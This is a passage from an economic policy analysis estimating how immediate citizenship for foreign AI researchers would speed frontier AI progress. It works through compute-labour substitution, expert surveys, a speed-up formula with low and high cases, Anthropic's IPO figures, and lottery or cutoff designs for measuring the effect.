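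The two versions lead to different conclusions from the same history because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if it could replace people. But models grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to pay. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

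The choice between the two versions depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a new training method that works in a small model reliably works in a large one, total compute matters and the first version is better. There is evidence that the largest past gains in efficiency grew with model size, which favours the second. Whitfill and Wu think the first version has better data, but they point out that if the first version were right, accounting for training compute should not have changed the answer.

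The data for both versions are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every lab in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs in the second version.

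The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. An error of the same factor in every year would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both estimates.

The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make people and compute mild complements. The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it in all their checks, but its margin of error allows values up to about 0.7. In the paper they wrote with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call their own findings inconclusive.

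If salaries are a third of research spending, an elasticity of 2.58 implies that 10 percent more researchers would raise research effort by 3.3 percent. An elasticity of exactly zero implies no gain unless the lab can also run more experiments. But at 0.1, which is well within the second estimate's margin of error, the gain would still be 2.4 percent. The choice between the two versions therefore matters much less for immigration policy than for predicting how AI could affect research.

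Even if researchers and chips were perfect complements, a lab with more chips than its staff could put to good use would still get the full 10 percent from extra researchers. Greg Brockman's account of the arguments over compute at OpenAI suggests that few frontier labs have chips to spare.

### What researchers believed

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade with less of each input. The table gives their median answers.

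| Imagined change | Less progress, 2016 survey | Less progress, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Cost of computing falls by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

Respondents to the 2022 survey estimated that halving the number of new insights would have reduced progress by twice as much as halving the number of researchers. They evidently thought that half as many researchers would still have found well over half of the insights, which would make sense if researchers often duplicate each other's work.

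If the same percentage increase in researchers always has the same proportional effect on progress, these answers imply that 10 percent more researchers would have made progress 4 to 5 percent faster. That estimate is probably too high for a frontier lab today, because the question covered the whole field over the decade before each survey, and much of that decade preceded the largest training runs.

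*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey from 2023, with 2,778 respondents. Respondents again expected the slower fall in computing costs to reduce AI progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress to reduce it the least. But opinions varied widely, and the differences between inputs were small enough that Grace and colleagues saw evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress.

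The questions also differed in severity. By the end of the imagined decade, computing would have cost four times as much as it really did, while the number of researchers would only have halved. When Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the survey in a journal in 2025, they warned that suspiciously many people had answered 0 or 100 percent, perhaps because they had misunderstood the question.

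### Better algorithms and larger training runs

Labs also improve their models by training them with more computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Each year, better algorithms also cut the compute needed to train a model of a given quality to about a third of what it was the year before. Together, these gains have the same effect as a 13.5-fold yearly increase in compute. Because the two gains multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms account for 42 percent of the total.

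The algorithms' share of progress is larger if it includes what labs do after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason for longer before it answers. Anthropic has informally estimated that these methods contribute another factor of three a year, which would raise the share to 59 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues collect several other estimates of yearly efficiency gains. The last column of the table shows the share of progress each estimate implies if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

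| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of progress from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5-fold | 21% |
| Main training run, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 38% |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 45% |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10-fold | 60% |

Another estimate is based on time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons, with a range of 31 to 71 percent. A little under half therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the share due to algorithms, though it could easily be a third or two thirds.

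Researchers account for only part of this progress. These estimates count any gain not explained by compute as algorithmic progress. That includes gains from better training data, and labs can buy some of that data from outside companies. Larger training runs also contributed, because they increased the biggest algorithmic gains.

The next table applies these figures to a lab with 10 percent more researchers and the same chips. It uses the earlier illustrative value of 0.5 for λ and a 45 percent share of progress from algorithms.

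| Elasticity of substitution | Extra research effort | Faster progress in algorithms | Faster progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If researchers never duplicated each other's work, λ would be 1 and the last two columns would roughly double.

The speed-up would also fade, because a lab that finds the easier ideas sooner has to start on the harder ones sooner. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. If that continues, a lab whose research effort stayed 3.3 percent higher would be about five days ahead in algorithms after a year, and its lead would eventually level off at about 11 days. For comparison, frontier labs increased their total staff by 10 percent every month or two between 2023 and 2025.

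### When AI does some of the research

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025. That was reasonable for most of the period they studied, but AI clearly contributes now. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code does not necessarily mean more useful research.

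Whether this makes an added researcher more or less valuable depends on what AI still can't do. Tadepalli divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Research needs both, and more of one only partly makes up for less of the other. Tadepalli measures AI labour as the number of researchers AI could replace on the tasks it can do, which depends on how many chips the lab has for running AI and how efficiently the lab uses them.

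In the model, L is human labour and X is AI labour. If AI can do more than X / (L + X) of the tasks, people and AI work on some of the same tasks. Total research labour is then L + X, and each new researcher adds one worker to a large workforce. If AI can do a smaller share, people do only the tasks that AI cannot do, and those tasks slow the rest of the research.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers. Using Tadepalli's main estimate of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks, ten more researchers would have the following effects:

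| AI labour | Share of tasks AI can do | Gain in total research labour from ten more researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50% | 0.67% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 0.25% |
| 30,000 | 50% | 0.90% |
| 30,000 | 90% | 0.19% |

More AI labour makes an added researcher more valuable if people still have to do half of the tasks. Once AI can do 90 percent of them, an added researcher contributes much less. Tadepalli's model does not include the compute needed for experiments, so a shortage of chips would reduce all four gains.

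AI seems to be taking over tasks quickly. The best models' time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human research work. Taken literally, that means AI would take over more than nine tenths of that work within a year. At the lowest value in Tadepalli's range for the length of research tasks, the share would still be more than three fifths.

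This estimate probably exaggerates how fast researchers will become replaceable, because the model ranks tasks only by how long they take a skilled person. Deciding which of ten projects should get a month of the lab's compute might take an experienced researcher an afternoon, yet be harder to automate than a week of programming. The estimate also relies on 96 tasks from METR's test suite, and a lab's real work may include more that are hard to specify or check.

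But judgement may not stay scarce for long either. Anthropic compared AI models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its Mythos Preview model beat the human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Other tests from the first half of 2026 gave mixed results. AI generally did better than people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but it often failed at complex debugging.

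People could become more valuable at the work AI can't do as AI makes the rest cheaper. Suppose two procedures each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only the first. At the start, a researcher who makes the second procedure 10 percent cheaper saves 5 percent of the total. After AI has made the first procedure ten times cheaper, the same improvement saves about 9 percent of the new total. AI can then do little more by itself, since even eliminating the first procedure would save only about 9 percent.

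An added researcher can also speed up AI's own contribution to research. A better algorithm produces a more capable model, which helps the lab find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for this feedback to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips, research productivity would have to rise by about 15 percent with each one-point gain in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of how capable models are.

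The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff estimated is equivalent to about 9 percent per point, which is probably too high. Even that is only 60 percent of the threshold, so each advance would lead to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original advance. An added researcher could therefore eventually contribute up to 2.5 times as much as they would without the feedback, though some of that contribution would come only after the lab had trained several new models.

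The feedback has been getting stronger and could pass the threshold at which progress becomes self-sustaining. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of it happening, because the data are too poor to estimate one. If progress did become self-sustaining, a researcher who had joined a frontier lab a year before might have brought that forward slightly, while one who joined a year after might add almost nothing.

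By the time many of the researchers added by a citizenship policy reached a frontier lab, AI might do most of what a typical new researcher does today. If good judgement is still scarce then, the policy would have a larger effect on progress if it attracted people who had it, but visa criteria based on past achievements may not identify them early in their careers.

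## Estimating the speed-up

A citizenship policy could add research labour to frontier labs in two ways. Researchers who already work there might get more done once they have secure status, and new researchers might join. A simple formula combines both effects with evidence on crowding out and chips to estimate the speed-up at the worldwide frontier over the policy's first two years.

### The formula

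a = s × g + m × q × (1 − d) × (1 − c)

speed-up = w × [(1 + a)^e − 1]

The first line gives *a*, the added research labour as a fraction of what the labs already have. Its inputs are:

- *s*, the share of lab researchers who would gain secure status;
- *g*, how much more each of them would then get done;
- *m*, the number of newcomers as a share of lab researchers;
- *q*, a newcomer's productivity relative to the average researcher already there;
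- *d*, the share of a newcomer's contribution that would have reached the frontier anyway;
- *c*, the share of the remainder that crowding out cancels.

In the second line, *e* measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to research labour. Doubling the labour makes algorithms improve 23 percent faster if *e* is 0.3, and 62 percent faster if *e* is 0.7. Better algorithms are only part of AI progress, so the last step multiplies by *w*, their share of it.

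### Two illustrative cases

The inputs in these two cases are assumptions, and evidence can replace some of them.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, share gaining secure status | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| *g*, their gain in output | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| *m*, newcomers | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| *q*, newcomers' relative productivity | 1.2 | 2 |
| *d*, would have reached the frontier anyway | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| *c*, crowding out | 0.3 | 0 |
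| *e*, response to labour | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| *w*, algorithms' share of progress | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the labs have 1,000 researchers. In the low case, 400 gain secure status and get 3 percent more done, which is like adding 12 researchers. The 100 newcomers do the work of 120, but half of that work would have happened at the frontier anyway, and crowding out removes 30 percent of the rest, leaving the work of 42. The labs have in effect gained 54 researchers, so *a* is 0.054. Algorithms then improve 1.6 percent faster, and overall progress is 0.8 percent faster. Two years of progress would arrive about six days early.

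In the high case, secure status adds the equivalent of 50 researchers and the newcomers add 480. Algorithms improve 35 percent faster and overall progress is 17 percent faster, so two years of progress would take three and a half months less.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

The best public figures on a frontier lab's staff and spending come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has also filed, but confidentially. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is nearly 9 percent a month. At that pace, the company would add 10 percent to its staff, the proportion of newcomers in the low case, in about five weeks, and the 30 percent in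 the high case in a little over three months.

These figures cover everyone from researchers to salespeople. Cunningham and colleagues have asked labs to publish separate counts of researchers and engineers, because total headcount is a poor guide to either. Without such counts, *s* is mostly a guess. Rahman reports that the government has approved 219 people for H-1Bs at Anthropic since fiscal 2021. That is equal to 4 percent of the company's current staff. If a quarter of the staff are researchers and all 219 are among them, they make up 17 percent of the researchers. Some of the 219 have probably left, received green cards or never done research, but other researchers will have O-1s or student work permits. A fifth seems a reasonable guess for *s*, which is half the figure in the low case.

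The spending figures help estimate *e*. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff and $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the computing went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. If every employee did research, pay would make up 35 percent of research spending. If researchers received half of the pay, their share would be 21 percent. By the rule that an input's share of a well-spent budget approximates its effect, 10 percent more researchers would raise research effort by about 2 to 3.5 percent.

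Stock-based compensation makes this share hard to measure. Anthropic's staff costs rose nearly sixfold in a year, and $1.9 billion of the rise was stock. Without that $1.9 billion, the 35 percent would fall to 17 percent. Other labs probably have the same problem, since *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* assumes salary is only 40 percent of total compensation at the four labs it covers.

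Anthropic manages its computing power as a single pool for research and customers, and says customers want more than it can supply. A new researcher's experiments therefore compete with paying customers and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason to expect a low *e*. But chips may soon be less scarce. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, nearly six times its rate of spending in early 2026. If researchers and chips are complements, that many new chips would make each added researcher more valuable and raise *e*.

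For now, 0.15 seems a reasonable value. It assumes that pay makes up 30 percent of research spending and that duplicated work halves the effect. The 30 percent is somewhat high, to allow for visa rules that stop labs from hiring people who would be worth more than their pay. For the high case's 0.7 to be right, an added researcher would have to contribute at least twice what the pay share implies, even if no work were duplicated.

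### An estimate closer to the evidence

The next table replaces the other assumptions with values that fit the evidence better. The first column sets each input to the end of its range that gives the smallest speed-up, and the last column uses the end that gives the largest.

| Input | Least favourable | Best guess | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| *g* | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
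| *m* | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| *q* | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| *d* | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| *c* | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *e* | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| *w* | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| **Speed-up** | **0.01%** | **0.13%** | **1.9%** |
| **Two years of progress arrive early by** | **2 hours** | **1 day** | **2 weeks** |

The values for *m* come from the estimate of 4 to 14 extra researchers for every 100 at US institutions. That estimate covers three to six years, so it is probably too high for two years. It is also too low because it leaves out people who would move from an American university to a lab. The two errors may roughly cancel. The values for *d* assume that a fifth to two fifths of the national gain is a worldwide gain.

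The best guess is about a sixth of the low case. Most of the difference comes from *e*, which is half as large, and from *d*, since most newcomers would have done similar work elsewhere. If one counted only research done in the United States, *d* would be zero and the best guess would be much larger, at 0.37 percent, or nearly three days.

Both extremes are unlikely, because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. If four of the inputs could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were unrelated, the combined error would typically be about fourfold, compared with sixteenfold if all four errors compounded.

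### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time in each of the two illustrative cases to help identify which inputs matter most. The first column of results shows the low case with a single input raised to its high value, and the second shows the high case with a single input reduced to its low value.

| Input changed | Low case, originally 0.8% | High case, originally 17.3% |
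|---|---|---|
| *s*, share gaining secure status | 0.8% | 17.0% |
| *g*, their gain in output | 1.2% | 16.3% |
| *m*, newcomers | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| *q*, relative productivity | 1.2% | 11.3% |
| *d*, would have reached the frontier anyway | 1.2% | 11.7% |
| *c*, crowding out | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| *e*, response to labour | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The number of newcomers and the response to labour have the largest effects in both cases, mainly because their ranges are wide. When *a* is small, the speed-up is close to *w* × *e* × *a*, so doubling *w* or *e* roughly doubles the result. Doubling *m* does nearly the same if most of the added labour comes from newcomers.

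The number of researchers who would gain secure status years earlier has little effect on the speed-up, even though existing staff might be most of the people a citizenship policy helped at frontier labs. In the best guess, doubling *g* from 2 to 4 percent would bring two years of progress forward by only another five hours.

Another export-control order could make *g* matter a lot. If there were a one in ten chance each year of a year-long ban that kept foreign researchers at every lab from doing half their work, secure status would add an expected 5 percent to their output, on top of the 2 percent. The best guess would then rise from one day to about a day and a half.

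### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every newcomer as fully productive from the day the policy starts. But the government would have to process applications, and people would have to finish projects, move and learn how their new lab works. If newcomers arrived at a steady rate over the two years and each contributed nothing for the first six months, their average contribution would be 28 percent of what the formula assumes. The low case would fall from six days to under three, and the high case from three and a half months to about one and a half. Colleagues would also lose time interviewing and training the newcomers.

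The speed-up would also fade as ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the long-run return to research at about one, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. In their model, a permanent 1 percent increase in effort therefore eventually makes algorithms 1 percent more efficient than they would have been, and the gap then stops growing. If duplicated work halves the effect of extra effort, as before, this fading reduces the speed-up from six days to three and a half in the low case, and to less than two months in the high case.

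Rare individuals could make the speed-up larger. Suppose the frontier labs have 5,000 researchers and gain 350 newcomers, 105 of whom would not otherwise have done frontier research. Suppose also that one in 1,000 such people makes a discovery that brings the whole frontier forward by a month. This rate is invented, and nobody knows the true one. There would then be about a 90 percent chance that none of the 105 makes such a discovery, but the expected gain would be about three days, three times the best guess for everything else combined. The average can therefore be a poor forecast, because the most likely result is almost no speed-up, with a small chance of a month.

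Other countries and companies would also respond. If Britain or Canada made a similar offer, some researchers who would have moved to San Francisco would stay in London or Toronto. China could restrict travel further. These responses would reduce the number of newcomers but could increase total AI research. A government that feared losing its researchers might pay them more or buy them more chips, and some of their results would contribute to frontier development.

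The two-year window excludes most of the students the policy might attract. Someone who started a five-year doctorate in 2027 because of the offer would not join a lab until 2032. In slower-moving fields, these students might be the largest long-run benefit, but in AI they may arrive too late to add much.

### Why a before-and-after comparison would fail

If the United States adopted the policy, comparing the pace of progress before and after would not isolate its effect, because too much else changes at frontier labs. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use of its models rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the company's models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. In the third quarter, the average engineer there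 contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, up from about eight times in the second quarter, although the two counts may not use the same measure. If immediate citizenship had begun in July 2026, someone comparing these numbers could have mistakenly attributed the increase to the policy.

More data would not help much. Suppose that, for unrelated reasons, the yearly rate of progress typically varies by 20 percent around its average. To distinguish a 17 percent speed-up from chance with reasonable confidence, an economist would need about 11 years of data from before the policy and 11 from after it. Detecting a speed-up of 0.8 percent would take about 5,000 years of data on each side.

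Comparing the United States with Britain would not solve the problem either. A comparison country should be unaffected by the policy, but this policy works partly by moving people out of Britain. Each move like Leila's would widen the gap in research between the two countries by far more than it added to total research. The same company may also do research in both countries, so a single model release cannot measure each country's progress separately.

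The timing of the policy would complicate the estimate too. Congress is most likely to pass such a law when it worries about losing researchers or falling behind China, and those worries might also lead it to spend more on chips and research.

### A lottery among eligible researchers

A better test would compare people instead of countries. The government could announce 1,000 immediate green cards for AI researchers, check who qualifies and draw the winners at random. Economists would then follow winners and losers for several years, wherever they went. The H-1B studies mostly compare companies and don't follow the people who lost the lottery, but this test would show directly how many losers did the same work in London or Beijing. It would provide evidence on *m* and *d* together.

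The lottery would not need to be large for this purpose. If 30 percent of the losers and 40 percent of the winners worked at frontier labs two years later, a study with about 350 people in each group would have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Measuring *g* would be much harder. If researchers' output varied so widely that its standard deviation equaled its average, detecting a 2 percent gain would take about 39,000 people in each group, which is probably more than the number of researchers at all the frontier labs.

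Crowding out could bias the study's estimate. If a lab has one opening and a winner takes it from a loser, comparing winners with losers shows a gain even though the lab has no more researchers than it would have had anyway. To detect this, the government could vary the odds by speciality, giving green cards to 80 percent of applicants who work on, say, making chips run models faster and to 20 percent of those who work on training data. If losers did worse than expected in specialities with many winners, that would suggest the winners were taking jobs from them.

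Even a perfect lottery would show only what happens when a small number of people get secure status. A programme for everyone might fill the labs' vacancies or prompt China to restrict travel, which 1,000 green cards would not do. The lottery would also be nearly useless for estimating the effect of one-in-a-thousand researchers.

### A cutoff or the labs' own records

A sharp eligibility rule could work almost as well as a lottery. If the law required a score of 70 points, people with 70 or 71 would be much like people with 68 or 69, apart from the green card, and economists could compare the two groups' later careers. The method fails if people can choose their side of the cutoff. With a salary threshold of $200,000, the figure Neufeld suggests, a lab would raise a $195,000 offer. A cutoff date is safer if it has already passed when Congress announces it, which is part of what made the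 Chinese Student Protection Act so useful. With either kind of cutoff, economists can measure the effect only on people close to it, who are seldom the strongest candidates.

The labs could start estimating this sooner, because they already know who entered the H-1B lottery, who won and when each green card arrived. They also have records of projects, experiments and performance reviews, which are better measures of research than patents or pay. Since the H-1B lottery now favours higher wages, a fair comparison would match winners with losers at the same wage level. Green card queues offer another comparison, because two Indian colleagues who joined the queue a week apart can fall on opposite sides of the State Department's monthly cutoff date. One then gets secure status months before the other for no reason related to talent. One lab would have too few such pairs, so several would need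 to pool their records without exposing their staff or research.

Anthropic's records from June 2026 could show what happens when foreign researchers lose access to a lab's best models. The order disrupted the whole company, but some teams had many more foreign persons than others. If those teams fell further behind their plans, the restrictions on foreign staff would be a plausible cause.

None of these comparisons would measure *e*, because they do not show how much a lab gains from extra labour when its chips stay fixed. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying each team's labour and its computing power for experiments. Adding people would be expensive, so they propose adding AI labour instead. But AI agents may be a poor substitute if the lab is short of good judgement about which experiments to run.

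Their easiest suggestion to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If a typical manager answered 20 percent for researchers, *e* would be about 0.26. If the same manager answered 50 percent for computing power, doubling both should give 80 percent, since 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. An answer well above 80 percent would suggest that researchers and computing power are complements. Managers may misjudge their own teams or favor whichever resource they last struggled to get. But a lab could run the survey in an afternoon, and the answers would directly inform one of the two most important inputs to the estimate.
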